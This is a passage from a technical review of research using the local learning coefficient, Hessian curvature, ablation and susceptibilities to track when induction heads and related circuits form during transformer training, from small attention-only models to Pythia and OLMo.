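2. Run the model again with nothing ablated, but insert the saved output of 1:5.
3. Compare the loss on the closing token with that of the untouched model.

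In the second run, the first-layer heads can still affect the prediction directly and through every other second-layer head, so any increase in loss must come from the input that head 1:5 was missing.

For nested brackets, the loss began to increase at about the time when the heads seemed, based on their refined LLCs, to be changing roles. For simple parentheses, the same intervention raised the loss somewhat during LM4 but had little effect by the end of LM5. The fully trained head can close a simple parenthesis largely without the first-layer multigram heads, but it needs them for nested brackets. This is plausibly because one attention layer can find an opening bracket by its token alone, whereas closing two brackets together requires information that one opened inside the other.

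This is causal evidence for a two-layer circuit other than induction, though only for one second-layer head on artificial sentences. The evidence for a wider circuit is weaker. K-composition between the first- and second-layer multigram heads rises during LM4, after falling in LM2, and each first-layer head's scores with the different second-layer multigram heads move closely together. But the plotted scores for these first-layer heads lie between about 0.02 and 0.08, and random matrices of this width score about 0.06. The rise therefore shows that the relationship between the heads is changing, but not that the second-layer heads read from the first-layer heads more than chance would produce.

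If the multigram circuit develops during LM4, the rise of 8.62 in the whole-model estimate cannot be attributed to the induction heads alone, because some of it may come from second-layer heads learning more complicated multigrams over the same steps.

### Three more runs

Wang and colleagues repeated the measurements on three models trained from other seeds. Head numbers don't correspond across runs, since any head in a layer can take on any role. The team had clustered the heads in the main run using an algorithm that compares the shapes of curves and ignores their heights. They then assigned each new head to the cluster its curve resembled most.

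| Run | Previous-token heads | Current-token head | Induction heads | Second layer, two clusters | First layer, three clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main run | 0:1, 0:4 | 0:5 | 1:6, 1:7 | Used for fitting | Used for fitting |
| Seed 2 | 0:1 | 0:6 | 1:0 | Finds the induction head | Puts 0:4 with the current-token head |
| Seed 3 | 0:4 | 0:2 | 1:6 | Finds the induction head | Leaves the current-token head among multigram heads |
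| Seed 4 | 0:0, 0:3 | 0:6 | 1:1, 1:3 | Finds both induction heads | Finds all three types |

The clusters correctly identified every induction head in the new runs, with no false positives. This is stronger evidence than the original clustering, because the researchers fitted the clusters before applying them to these curves. In the first layer, the clusters classified every head correctly in only one of the three runs. The transfer also works even though the whole-model curve differs between runs and, in some, doesn't fall during LM3.

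Two of the four runs have only one induction head, so the staggered formation of two heads cannot be a general feature of LM4. Seed 4 is the only new run in which the staggering could recur. Computing its ICL score with 1:1 and then 1:3 ablated would show whether its two heads also mature thousands of steps apart.

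## What does the learning coefficient add to loss, behavior and attention patterns?

Anyone who knows what an induction head is can find one without the local learning coefficient (LLC). In the main run, prefix-matching scores identify heads 1:6 and 1:7 from attention patterns on random tokens alone. The argument for the LLC is that it could detect a change like the formation of these heads when nobody knows what to look for. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the stage paper, describes the LLC as an "unsupervised" alternative to progress measures, which are scores designed to track one particular ability.

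Induction heads are a convenient test of this claim because researchers already know what happened. The table compares eight signals by whether they locate the start and end of induction head formation, and by what a researcher has to know or choose before using each signal.

| Signal | Needed beforehand | Start, near step 8,500 | End, near step 17,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test loss | Nothing | A bump, but no clear boundary | No |
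| ICL score | The idea that the model may learn to use distant context | Yes, the score begins to fall | Roughly, where the fall flattens out |
| Prefix-matching score | The induction pattern | Yes, for each head | Roughly, where the rise flattens out |
| K-composition | The circuit's two-layer design | Too early, from about step 900 | Unclear |
| Ablation | Which components to remove | Clear for 1:7, poor for 1:6 | Unclear |
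| Hessian trace | Nothing about the circuit | Yes | No, it keeps rising |
| Essential dynamics | A set of test inputs | No, the nearest turn is at about 7,000 | Yes, at about 17,700 |
| Estimated LLC | Nothing about the circuit, but tuned sampler settings | Yes, in the main run | Yes, given a suitable tolerance |

The two dates come from the LLC curve, so the comparison favors the LLC. It is still worth making because the prefix-matching scores begin to rise at about the first date, and the ICL score drops between the two dates.

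### What the loss curve hides

In 2022, Olsson and colleagues saw a bump in the loss curve when induction heads formed, and the main run has one too. But the curve doesn't clearly show where the change begins or ends, and it hardly separates LM2, LM3 and LM4.

The comparison is slightly biased against the loss, because the boundary procedure identifies where a curve is nearly flat, and a loss that falls by about 0.4 nats with every doubling of training time is never flat. A procedure designed for the loss would detect changes in its slope instead. Hoogland and colleagues plot the slopes of the loss, the overall size of the weights and the LLC, but they don't report what boundaries the first two would give.

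Researchers can also learn more from the loss by measuring it against a different reference. Wang and colleagues could distinguish the bigram and multigram stages by comparing the model's predictions with those of trained models with zero or one attention layers. This method requires trained reference models but no sampling. Researchers must also guess that the model will use simpler strategies before reaching its final one, and they may have no such guess when studying an unfamiliar ability.

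The LLC can show when a change happens without a prior guess about what is changing, but it doesn't identify the change. The LLC curve of the main run shows only that something leveled off around step 17,000. Learning that it involved induction also takes the ICL score, to show the change in behavior, and the prefix-matching score, to show which heads were responsible. The curve can also miss changes, such as the separate formation of the two induction heads within LM4. Hoogland and colleagues expect only large-scale developments to produce visible plateaus.

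The regression transformer is a better example of the LLC leading to a discovery than the language model, because induction heads were already well known. The regression transformer's loss barely moved during the two stages in which its estimated LLC fell, so the loss curve gave little reason to look closely at them. The team examined those stages and found that the model was getting worse on inputs much larger than those typical in training, even as it improved on typical ones. It had also begun to read its prediction from only a few dimensions of the residual stream. The multigram circuit in the language model is a similar case, because Wang and colleagues looked for it after seeing how the heads' learning coefficients changed.

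### Curvature is a close rival

The Hessian trace needs no more knowledge of the circuit than the LLC does, and it is easier to tune. To estimate it, one draws a vector $v$ whose entries are randomly $+1$ or $-1$ and computes $v^T H v$, where $H$ is the Hessian. The terms that mix different weights cancel on average, which leaves the sum of the diagonal:

$$\mathrm{Tr}(H)=\mathbb{E}\big[v^T H v\big].$$

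Wang and colleagues used 50 such vectors and 100 text samples at each checkpoint. They found that lowering these numbers made the curve noisier but had little other effect, whereas LLC estimates depend on careful tuning. The two methods take a similar amount of computation.

In the main run, the trace marks the boundaries at steps 900 and 8,500. This is the strongest evidence against a special role for the LLC, since a simpler and more familiar measure shows when induction heads start to form in the same model. But the trace doesn't mark the boundary at step 6,500, where previous-token heads begin to form. It also keeps rising after step 17,000, so it doesn't show when induction heads finish forming.

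The estimator's formula for a quadratic loss suggests why the trace and the estimated LLC diverge after LM4. The trace grows whenever any direction becomes steeper, but each direction contributes at most 1/2 to the estimated LLC, so steepening a direction whose curvature is already well above 4.6 barely changes the estimate. If late training mainly steepens such directions, the trace will keep rising while the estimated LLC stays almost level. Measuring the individual curvatures at a few late checkpoints would show whether this happens.

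The LLC has a clearer advantage in the regression transformer, where Hoogland and colleagues found that the Hessian trace and the largest curvatures reveal only one of the four boundaries. Curvature and LLC first rise together, but from about step 20,000 the curvature falls while the LLC is still rising. After step 40,000 both fall. At about step 120,000 the curvature starts rising again, but the LLC keeps falling for another 200,000 steps.

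The sampler settings may be part of the reason the two measures agree better in the language model. For the regression model, the team used $n\beta=66.7$ and $\gamma=13.3$, so a direction contributes half its full amount at a curvature of 0.2. In the language model, that takes a curvature of 4.6. The lower the threshold, the more directions contribute close to their maximum, and the more the estimate resembles a count of directions instead of a sum of curvatures. (The two losses are in different units, so the thresholds are not strictly comparable.)

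Wang and colleagues tried two other measures of curvature in the main run. One was the trace of the Fisher information matrix, which equals the Hessian when the text comes from the model instead of the training data. Unlike the Hessian, this matrix can't have negative curvatures. Its trace had broadly the same shape as the Hessian trace but was noisier, partly because the model has to generate new text at every checkpoint. The team did not pursue it.

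The other was the Hessian's rank, the number of directions with nonzero curvature. In theory this is closer to the LLC, which must be at least half the rank. But measuring the rank means choosing how small a curvature counts as zero, and the curvatures changed enormously during training. With a fixed threshold of 500, the count barely changed early on. With a threshold of 7 percent of the largest curvature, the team could not interpret the resulting curve. Both thresholds are crude. For example, a direction with curvature 100 contributes almost its full amount to the LLC estimate but nothing to a count that starts at 500. Wang and colleagues call the rank results inconclusive.

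### Removing heads

Ablation is another way to look for important components without knowing what they do. Wang and colleagues ablated every head throughout training in three ways: setting its output to zero, replacing it with its average, or replacing it with the head's output on a different text, which they call resampling. The ablation score is the resulting increase in loss.

The score for head 1:7 rises distinctly in LM4. The curve for head 1:6 also differs from those of the multigram heads, but much less clearly. Hessian traces of single heads have the same weakness, because 1:7 peaks later than the other heads but 1:6 could be mistaken for a multigram head. The LLC curves of the two induction heads, by contrast, are similar to each other and different from those of the other heads in the layer.

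This is good evidence that the LLC captures something the other two measures miss. Even if nobody had heard of induction heads, the LLC curves would have suggested that heads 1:6 and 1:7 were doing related work. However, the clustering used LLC estimates on program code as well as general text. Code was a fortunate choice for detecting induction because it is so repetitive, and someone looking for an unknown mechanism might not choose text that would reveal it.

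Ablation takes less compute than estimating the LLC, and it more clearly distinguishes head 0:0 from the other first-layer multigram heads. This head's ablation scores are much higher than theirs for most of training, while its LLC curve is only somewhat higher and has a similar shape. At step 8,500, the head spreads its attention over the single spaces in the preceding text, an odd pattern that has largely disappeared by the end of training.

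The scores of the two previous-token heads rise during LM4, although their attention patterns begin to change in LM3. This would make sense if much of their value comes from the induction heads that read their output. Ablation shows when the rest of the model starts to depend on a head, which can be later than the change in the head's own behavior that is visible in its attention pattern.

At the end of training, resampling ablation ranks the heads in almost the same order as their learning coefficients, and the Hessian traces give a similar order. For a finished model, the LLC may therefore add little to a measure that takes less compute. Its advantage is mainly in the shape of its curves over training. Wang and colleagues describe the LLC as a kind of ablation that disturbs weights instead of activations.

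### Watching the outputs move

The 2024 version of the stage paper had a second method for finding boundaries, which looks for sharp turns in the path of the model's outputs during training. The paper calls it essential dynamics, a name borrowed from the study of moving molecules. To locate a turn, Hoogland and colleagues find the circle that best fits the path at each point and trace how the center of this circle moves. If the path bends around a fixed point for a while, many neighboring points share nearly the same circle. The trace of the centers then slows down and comes to a sharp tip, called a cusp. (A sharp turn in the path itself also counts.)

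The team calls a single point in the space of outputs a form if it accounts for such a turn in every two-dimensional view of the path at the same training step. The language model has two forms, one near the start of LM3 and one near the end of LM4.

A form is a set of outputs, so researchers can translate it back into predictions and try to interpret it. According to *Stagewise Development in Neural Networks* (2024), the team's post accompanying the paper, the first form corresponds to completing words, after which the next token should start with a space, and the second corresponds to induction. If these readings are right, essential dynamics gives a hint of what changed as well as when, while the LLC cannot show what changed.

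The idea goes back to 2022, when Olsson and colleagues plotted training paths this way. They saw the first turn in models with up to 13 billion parameters, though they had so few checkpoints that it looked like a sharp corner. The method therefore seems to work on large models, and it doesn't require sampling around each checkpoint.

The method matches the LLC less closely in the regression transformer. Forms appear at steps 2,500, 34,500, 106,100 and 168,900, while the LLC boundaries are at 1,000, 40,000, 126,000 and 320,000. The 2024 paper counts the first three forms as support for the first three boundaries, even though 2,500 is two and a half times 1,000, and suggests that the fourth form may divide one of the stages in two. This much leeway makes it easier to find agreement. The companion post says that the study of forms still "requires many more sanity checks", and the 2025 version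 of the paper omits the method.

### Were the stages read into the curve?

Hoogland and colleagues first found the stage boundaries, then looked for changes in the model that coincided with them. Finding a change in a stage is weak evidence that the stage is real, because with enough measurements, something will change during any long stretch of training.

There were limits on what this search could find. The prefix-matching and ICL scores date from 2022, so nobody designed them to fit this curve. A method that could explain any interval at all should also have found something significant in LM5, which takes up about two-thirds of the training steps, but this search found nothing significant there.

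The date of a change is also more informative than its presence. Suppose a change counts as a match if it starts or ends within a factor of 1.2 of a boundary. On a logarithmic scale from step 100 to step 50,000, the four boundaries cover about 22 percent of training. One match could easily be luck, but four independent matches would have a probability of about 1 in 400. The main run has four candidates: the minimum of the bigram score, the first use of positions, and the onsets of previous-token attention and of prefix matching. These aren't independent, because a model that starts using positions has to move away from bigram predictions, and an induction head can't show its pattern until the first layer supplies the previous token. The probability of four chance matches must therefore be higher than 1 in 400, though the matches are probably not all accidental.

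The stages could also arise simply because some abilities require others. Each ability would then follow an S-shaped curve that starts when the parts it needs become available, and several such curves with different starting points would look like a series of stages. The toy model of Singh and colleagues produces this kind of abrupt change, although it is not formulated in terms of degeneracy.

I think the LLC estimate can still be used to detect bursts of learning despite this objection, because it can register a burst whatever caused it. But the objection does weaken the claim that a shifting trade-off between loss and degeneracy produces the stages. To support that claim, the theory would have to predict something that dependencies between abilities do not.

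The basic free energy crossing predicts that each successive move should reduce the loss by less per unit increase in LLC than the one before. In the main run, the loss fell by 0.088 nats per unit increase in estimated LLC in LM1, 0.054 in LM2 and 0.046 in LM4, as predicted. But it fell by 0.19 nats per unit in LM5, and LM3 doesn't fit the prediction either, because the loss and the estimated LLC fell together.

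Even the part of this pattern that agrees with the theory is poor evidence, because the LLC estimate includes the checkpoint's own loss. When the perturbed loss stays constant, as it nearly did in LM4, the loss always falls by $1/21.7$, or 0.046 nats, for each unit the estimated LLC rises, whatever the model is learning. The fall in loss and the rise in estimated LLC during that stage are therefore not separate evidence that something happened.

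The estimated LLC is still more than an inverted loss curve. Over the whole run, the loss fell by 4.47 nats. If the perturbed loss had stayed constant, the estimate would have risen by 97, but it rose by only 58. Anything the estimate adds to the loss curve comes from the perturbed loss, so plotting the perturbed loss separately would make that contribution easier to judge.

Comparisons between heads avoid this problem. On a given text, the estimates for all 16 heads subtract the same checkpoint loss, so it cancels in these comparisons. The differences between induction heads and multigram heads come entirely from how much the perturbations raise the loss. This is one reason to trust the separation of the heads more than the rise of the whole-model curve.

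### From "drives" to "and"

The team's claims became more cautious over time. The first version, *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning*, states in its abstract that in-context learning emerges "in discrete developmental stages", with evidence from a single language-model run. The bolder companion post says that finding stages in more realistic models "validates a major prediction of SLT" (singular learning theory), and its list of plans ends with "We now think this is actually going to work."

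The same post admits to "a slight sleight of hand" in applying the LLC to checkpoints where the loss still has a slope. It also describes the LLC as a measure of "basin broadness", a phrase the team later advised against.

*Loss landscape geometry reveals stagewise development of transformers*, a 2024 workshop paper by Wang, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, presents the geometry as a way of seeing the stages. In the next title, degeneracy "drives" the stages, which is a causal claim that the paper's text did not support. Hoogland and colleagues describe their findings in that text as "preliminary evidence of a fundamental link" and leave establishing causation to future work.

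The 2025 title replaces "drives" with "and", and the abstract says that the findings provide "suggestive evidence" that degeneracy and development are linked. This more modest wording fits the experiments better, because Hoogland and colleagues tracked degeneracy, structure and behavior through ordinary training runs without intervening on one to see whether the others changed. They had added four more language-model runs by the 2025 version, but the main run's stage boundaries and changes in loss and estimated LLC are the same as in the first version, so the new wording doesn't reflect a failed replication or a corrected number.

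## Can changing the training data move the formation of induction heads, and do the findings hold in larger models?

In *Patterning*, George Wang and Daniel Murfet changed how much certain tokens counted toward the training loss, which made induction heads form earlier or hardly at all. They chose the tokens using susceptibilities, which are estimated with the same kind of sampling as the LLC. Researchers have estimated both the LLC and susceptibilities in models with a billion or more parameters, but no published study appears to have checked whether an LLC boundary coincides with the formation of induction heads in a model of that size.

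### Susceptibilities

A head's susceptibility is, roughly, the rate at which its estimated learning coefficient changes as the text used to measure it shifts. Baker and colleagues define it by mixing a small share $h$ of new text into the training distribution. For a component $C$, such as an attention head, let $\phi_C$ be the increase in loss when only that component's weights move away from the checkpoint. The susceptibility is

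$$\chi^C=\frac{1}{n\beta}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial h}\big\langle\phi_C\big\rangle_h\Big|_{h=0},$$

where the average is over the localized posterior, the distribution that SGLD samples for an LLC estimate, with the loss computed on the mixture.

There is no need to sample again for every mixture. Adding the new text multiplies the probability of each setting $w$ by about $1-n\beta h\,\Delta\ell(w)$, up to normalization, where $\Delta\ell$ is the loss on the new text minus the loss on the training text. This shifts the average of $\phi_C$ by $-n\beta h$ times its covariance with $\Delta\ell$. For a shift toward a single token $y$ in a context $x$, the result is

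$$\chi^C_{xy}=-\mathrm{Cov}\big[\phi_C,\;\ell_{xy}-\ell\,\big],$$

where $\ell_{xy}$ is the loss on that token and $\ell$ is the average loss. The same samples can therefore serve for any number of tokens.

The covariance is positive, and the susceptibility negative, if the perturbations of a head that do the most damage overall do even more damage to the prediction of $y$. Baker and colleagues then say that the head "expresses" $y$. If those perturbations damage the prediction of $y$ less than that of other tokens, the susceptibility is positive, and they say that the head "suppresses" $y$.

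### The induction circuit as a second component

Baker and colleagues applied this to the two-layer model from the main run. They sampled 20,000 tokens from each of their datasets and built one matrix per layer, with a row for every token and a column for every head. They then used principal component analysis to find the patterns that account for most of the variation.

The first component is nearly the same for all heads and explains 95.3 percent of the variance in the first layer and 99.1 percent in the second. The second component explains only 1.83 and 0.39 percent, but it separates the heads by function. The five heads with positive values (0:1, 0:4, 0:5, 1:6 and 1:7) are the previous-token heads, the current-token head and the induction heads, which Baker and colleagues together call the induction circuit. The other 11 heads have negative values.

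The tokens divide similarly, with induction patterns at one end of the second component and word endings at the other. An induction pattern here is a pair of tokens that has already occurred in the context and is not a common bigram (the second token follows the first at most 5 percent of the time).

The second component picked out the induction circuit in all four training runs the team examined. There are 127 ways to divide eight heads into two groups, so a match in every layer of every run is very unlikely to be chance, however little variance the component explains. The analysis did not use prefix-matching scores. But Baker and colleagues had chosen the token categories in advance, including induction patterns, so the result is more a validation of the method than a discovery.

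The large first component may partly come from the way the team estimates susceptibilities. They average $\phi_C$ over chains that move only one head, but they average $\ell_{xy}-\ell$ over chains that move the whole model. Compared with a covariance computed from the single-head chains alone, this adds the term

$$\langle\phi_C\rangle_{\text{head}}\Big(\langle\ell_{xy}-\ell\rangle_{\text{model}}-\langle\ell_{xy}-\ell\rangle_{\text{head}}\Big).$$

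The whole-model average for a token is the same for every head, so the term should push all heads in the same direction. It should be positive for tokens whose predictions are unusually fragile. The first component is positive for word endings, induction patterns and closing brackets, and negative for the starts of words, which are already harder to predict. But Baker and colleagues found very little correlation between susceptibilities and per-token losses, so fragility probably isn't the whole explanation.

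The labels "express" and "suppress" make sense only for standardized susceptibilities, which compare a head's response to one token with its responses to others. According to Wang and Murfet, the raw susceptibilities for induction patterns are positive for every head, including the induction heads. Taken literally, these positive values would mean that induction heads suppress the patterns they predict.

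### The link across the five stages

*Embryology of a Language Model* tracks the same measurements through training, with all 16 heads in one matrix. The team mapped the tokens at steps 900, 9,000, 17,500 and 49,900, close to the ends of LM1, LM3, LM4 and LM5, using UMAP, which places tokens with similar susceptibilities near each other.

In LM2, the average susceptibility for induction patterns is small and negative until about step 2,000. It then rises slowly at first, then rapidly from shortly before step 10,000. Like K-composition, it starts to change thousands of steps before the induction heads show their attention pattern.

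Induction patterns are still mixed with other tokens on the map at step 9,000, but they form a distinct band by step 17,500. Over the same period, which is nearly all of LM4, the second component's share of the variance among induction tokens increases from 2.3 to 6.4 percent. Both the susceptibilities and the prefix-matching scores thus show that most of the change happens in LM4.

The maps also show an unexpected cluster, which the team calls the spacing fin, made up of whitespace tokens that follow long runs of whitespace. The fin has separated from the other tokens by step 9,000, joins them at one end by step 17,500, and joins them at the other end during LM5. The team suspects that the model has learned to count spaces but has not identified the mechanism. The fin is probably more prominent because their tokenizer often leaves spaces as separate tokens. UMAP can also distort distances,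 so the reattachment is only weak evidence of a change in LM5.

### Reweighting the training text

If the second component links certain tokens to the induction circuit, then changing the weight of those tokens should change the circuit. Wang and Murfet express this as an equation. Let $\chi$ be the matrix of susceptibilities and $dh$ a small change in how much each token counts. The averages $\mu$ of the components' $\phi_C$ then change by

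$$d\mu=\chi\,dh,$$

ignoring a constant factor. To produce a desired change $d\mu$, one can solve for the smallest suitable change in the data, $dh=\chi^{\dagger}d\mu$, where $\chi^{\dagger}$ is the pseudoinverse. If the target is the pattern of heads in one principal component, the solution is the matching pattern of tokens. For the induction circuit, this means weighting tokens by their position on the second component.

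The researchers measured susceptibilities in the fully trained model, on enough text for about 4,000 training steps. They then trained new models of the same design on this text for up to about 20,000 steps, or roughly five passes through it. They gave tokens below −2 on the second component a chosen weight, kept tokens above 0 at a weight of 1, and varied the weight linearly in between. With a chosen weight of 4, for instance, a token at −1 had a weight of 2.5.

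They tried four weights and trained four models with each. The last column of the table comes from a single model per condition.

| Condition | Weight of strong induction tokens | Induction heads | Variance explained by the second component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repress-0x | 0 | Almost none | 0.98% |
| Baseline-1x | 1 | Usually one, sometimes two | 2.96% |
| Induce-2x | 2 | Earlier and stronger than baseline | 2.88% |
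| Induce-4x | 4 | Earlier and stronger, often three | 2.16% |

The direction of the effect is clear, but Wang and Murfet plot the prefix-matching scores over training without giving step counts for when the heads form, so the size of the effect in steps is unclear.

They also describe the Repress-0x result in two ways. They write in their conclusion that the circuit did not form at all, but in their results that suppression "seems to almost entirely prevent" induction heads. The second wording is safer because tokens between −2 and 0 still counted in part, so some incentive to copy remained. The runs also ended only about 3,000 steps after LM4 ends in the main run, so a long delay could look like prevention.

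The previous-token heads responded similarly. They formed sooner with extra weight on induction tokens and stayed weaker without those tokens, even though the text still contained n-grams, which previous-token attention also helps predict. Much of the pressure to develop strong previous-token heads in this model therefore seems to come from induction.

The intervention had side effects. In Repress-0x, susceptibilities also changed for parts of words, word endings, numbers and opening brackets. All the reweighted models, including those with more induction heads, had a higher loss on ordinary text than the baseline. For Repress-0x and Induce-2x, the loss curves separated from the baseline's at about the time the circuit normally forms.

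### Would a simpler rule have worked?

Any reasonable theory of induction heads predicts that they will not form easily when copying no longer lowers the training loss. Wang and Murfet mostly suppressed tokens that copying can predict. In an abstract about an enzyme, for example, the most strongly marked tokens are in rare biological terms, and only after the first appearance of each term.

The Hapax model of Şahin and colleagues had already shown this without susceptibilities, and their experiment included a control with randomly masked tokens.

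Wang and Murfet compared their models only with the unweighted baseline, which controls for the repeated passes over a smaller dataset but not for the amount of training signal removed. They also did not test choosing tokens with a simple rule for finding repeated pairs. Their experiment therefore shows that tokens chosen using susceptibilities can control the circuit, but not that using susceptibilities yields better tokens than searching for repeats.

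The comparison matters because measuring the susceptibilities took about 7.7 billion forward passes, around 500 times the compute used to train the small model. The measurement also required a trained model that already had induction heads. Wang and Murfet suggest training a second model to predict susceptibilities, which would take less compute.

The experiment also leaves open whether a change in the LLC causes induction heads to form. Wang and Murfet did not report LLC curves for the reweighted models, so we don't know whether the boundaries of LM4 moved along with the heads. Even if the boundaries did move, the reweighting changes both the gradients and the loss landscape. The LLC could have shifted because the circuit formed, or the data could have caused both.

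### Using the learning coefficient as a target

Another experiment in *Patterning* tests the LLC more directly, though on a different task. Small transformers learn to recognize correctly nested strings of parentheses. Their training data exclude strings that have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but are incorrectly nested, so a model can get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by counting. On the excluded strings, accuracy is near 1 for a model that checks nesting and near 0 for one that counts.

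When two rules have equal loss, the free energy formula favors the one with the lower LLC. Wang and Murfet therefore used susceptibilities to find training strings that would raise the LLC of one rule more than that of the other. Strings that were correctly nested except for two extra closing parentheses at the end seemed likely to raise the nesting rule's LLC more. When they evaluated existing models on data enriched with such strings, the estimated LLC rose for models that check nesting and hardly changed for models that count. They then trained 100 new models on the enriched data. All 100 learned to count, with an average accuracy of 0.004 on the excluded strings, compared with 0.310 for 100 models trained on the original data.

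Wang and Murfet expected a second set of strings to raise the LLC of the counting rule, but the estimate fell for both rules, and fell more for the nesting rule. The difference between the rules still moved in the intended direction, and average accuracy on the excluded strings rose to 0.497. They suggest that the change in data may have been too large for a linear approximation.

This is better evidence for the LLC as a guide to intervention than the induction experiment, because it includes LLC measurements whose relative changes matched the outcomes. But the added strings also change which rules are useful to learn. A model can reject the first set by counting, while the second set contains strings with too many closing parentheses for much of their length, which rewards a model for detecting incorrect nesting. Gradient descent could arrive at the same rules for these reasons, whatever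 their LLCs.

### Measurements in larger models

Measuring susceptibilities is affordable for single checkpoints of larger models. Baker and colleagues measured all 384 heads of Pythia-410M for about $2,000 and those of Pythia-1.4B for about $5,000. Following Pythia-1.4B through training at 29 checkpoints, as they did for the small model, would cost about $145,000, although they expect a subset of the heads would be enough.

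*Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026) measured susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens in Pythia-14M, which has MLPs as well as attention heads. It found 510 clusters of tokens with similar susceptibilities, such as sentence openings, exponents in formulas and brackets in multiple-choice questions. Half of the clusters matched features found by sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break a model's activations into simpler parts, although these autoencoders came from the larger Pythia-70M. The clusters also stayed coherent in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. Susceptibilities therefore reflect meaningful structure beyond the attention-only model, but these results come from trained models, so they do not show when induction heads formed.

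Urdshals and colleagues estimated the LLC for larger models, Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They also compressed these models and found that the LLC estimates were linked to compressibility. Nobody knows the true LLC of a model this large, so they regard the link as an independent check on the estimates.

The check is only partly independent of the LLC estimate. Storing weights with fewer bits changes each one slightly, so this kind of compressibility depends on how much such changes damage the model. The LLC estimator measures much the same thing with random noise. The agreement supports the estimate as a measure of sensitivity, but ordinary curvature could also produce that agreement. The study also does not compare the LLC with the formation of any circuit.

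### An exact control for curvature

Besides testing the estimator, Ji and colleagues used all 154 public checkpoints of Pythia-1B to compare the model's geometry with a bracket-matching circuit they had identified independently. This circuit is different from the induction circuit, and the model learns bracket matching gradually.

They first identified the circuit using interventions alone. It has 26 components, including heads and MLPs that track which brackets are open. When they removed the part of these components' outputs that carries this information, accuracy on closing brackets fell from 61.4 to 14.8 percent. Removing random parts of the same size left accuracy between 58.4 and 62.6 percent.

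To measure the geometry, they replaced the ordinary loss with the divergence from the checkpoint's own predictions. This makes every checkpoint an exact minimum, which avoids the problem of measuring LLCs in the middle of training. They then moved one component's weights in random directions, by a fraction $r$ of their typical size, and kept only displacements that preserved the model's predictions. The average increase in loss is

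$$\bar K(r)=A\,r^2+B\,r^4+\dots$$

Here $A$ is half the trace of the Fisher information matrix, which measures curvature for this loss. The coefficient $B$ contains the first correction beyond curvature. Evaluating the quadratic approximation on the same displacements shows how much of each measurement is due to curvature.

Near the trained weights, a quadratic approximation describes the loss almost completely. For displacements of 2.5 percent, the actual loss differed from the approximation by a median of 0.04 percent. Even with settings that favored low losses much more strongly, the quartic correction was only 0.032 percent of the LLC estimate. When Ji and colleagues controlled for curvature, the quartic coefficient also had a slightly negative relationship with a component's importance.

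They then checked whether the curvature measures change at the same time as the effect of ablating a component. The table gives median rank correlations between changes from one checkpoint to the next, after controlling for the model's loss, the size of its weights and the training step.

| Measure of a component | Correlation with its own ablation effect | Correlation with the model-wide median effect |
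|---|---|---|
| Fisher trace | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Count of steep directions | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Curvature when scaling the component's output | 0.97 | 0.12 |

The Fisher trace mostly follows a trend shared by the whole model. The count of steep directions is the quadratic part of the LLC estimate at a very high $n\beta$, so it is the closest of the three measures to the LLC. It is more specific to each component than the Fisher trace, but across the 26 circuit components its correlation with ablation effects was only 0.09. Ji and colleagues explain that these components became more important by growing stronger in directions that were already steep, which the count doesn't measure. The third measure works best, unsurprisingly, because scaling down a component's output is a mild form of ablation.

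Some evidence favors higher-order information. When two components affect each other's role, the effect of removing both differs from the sum of the effects of removing each alone. In 43 pairs from the circuit, terms beyond curvature correlated with this difference at 0.14 to 0.16, compared with 0.05 in control pairs. These correlations are weak, but they appeared in three separate batches of text.

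Estimates from standard SGLD chains, which move much farther from the checkpoint, also correlated at 0.46 with how well the model represented the distance to the last unclosed bracket. No local measure tracked this. A standard estimate can therefore contain useful information beyond local curvature, but that information comes from weights at which the model's predictions have already changed.

These results are evidence against treating an estimated LLC in a large model as a direct measure of higher-order degeneracy, but they come from one model and mainly one artificial task. In that model, the rankings of the final components by a sampled LLC estimate and by ablation had a correlation of 0.64 on artificial brackets, but only 0.16 on brackets in natural text.

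### Induction heads and attention sinks

Larger models also reorganize their attention more than once. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) compared induction heads with attention sinks, which are heads that attend mostly to the first token regardless of the text. Xu used ten checkpoints from each of three models with about a billion active parameters, and counted a head as an induction head if it attended to the correct token at least 50 times as strongly as to an average other position.

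| Model | At least three induction heads | Half of all heads are sinks |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 6 billion tokens | 300 billion tokens |
| OLMo 1B | 23 billion tokens | 264 billion tokens |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 20 billion tokens | 419 billion tokens |

OLMo and OLMoE trained on the same collection of web text, but OLMoE sends each token through only some of its MLPs. Attention sinks became widespread after 11 times as many tokens as induction heads in OLMo, and 21 times as many in OLMoE. The gap in OLMoE could be larger, because its first public checkpoint, at 20 billion tokens, already has induction heads.

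The dates for Pythia-1B are also rough. Its strongest induction head scored 3.9 at 1.1 billion tokens and 172 at the next checkpoint, 6.3 billion. This interval contains the window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens that Olsson and colleagues reported. A few sinks also appeared in the interval, so it is unknown whether they formed before or after the induction head.

A plateau in a large model's LLC curve could therefore reflect the spread of sinks instead of the formation of induction heads. In OLMo, the share of heads that were sinks jumped from 7 to 70 percent between two neighboring checkpoints, at 117 and 264 billion tokens. A change in most of the heads could easily affect a whole-model estimate more than the formation of three induction heads would.

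Tracking individual heads would also be difficult, because the induction heads at the end of training are often not the ones that formed first. In each model, only about a third of the heads in either the earliest or the final induction circuit were in both. OLMoE's two strongest early induction heads had almost completely lost the pattern by the end. Wang and colleagues assigned roles in the small model mostly from the final checkpoint, but doing the same in a larger model could miss the heads responsible for the original change.

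Xu measured attention patterns and activations, not LLCs. Ji and colleagues measured the geometry of Pythia-1B throughout the same training run, but on brackets. Nobody appears to have estimated the LLC at enough checkpoints around the formation of induction heads in a billion-parameter model to tell whether the LLC curve has boundaries there.
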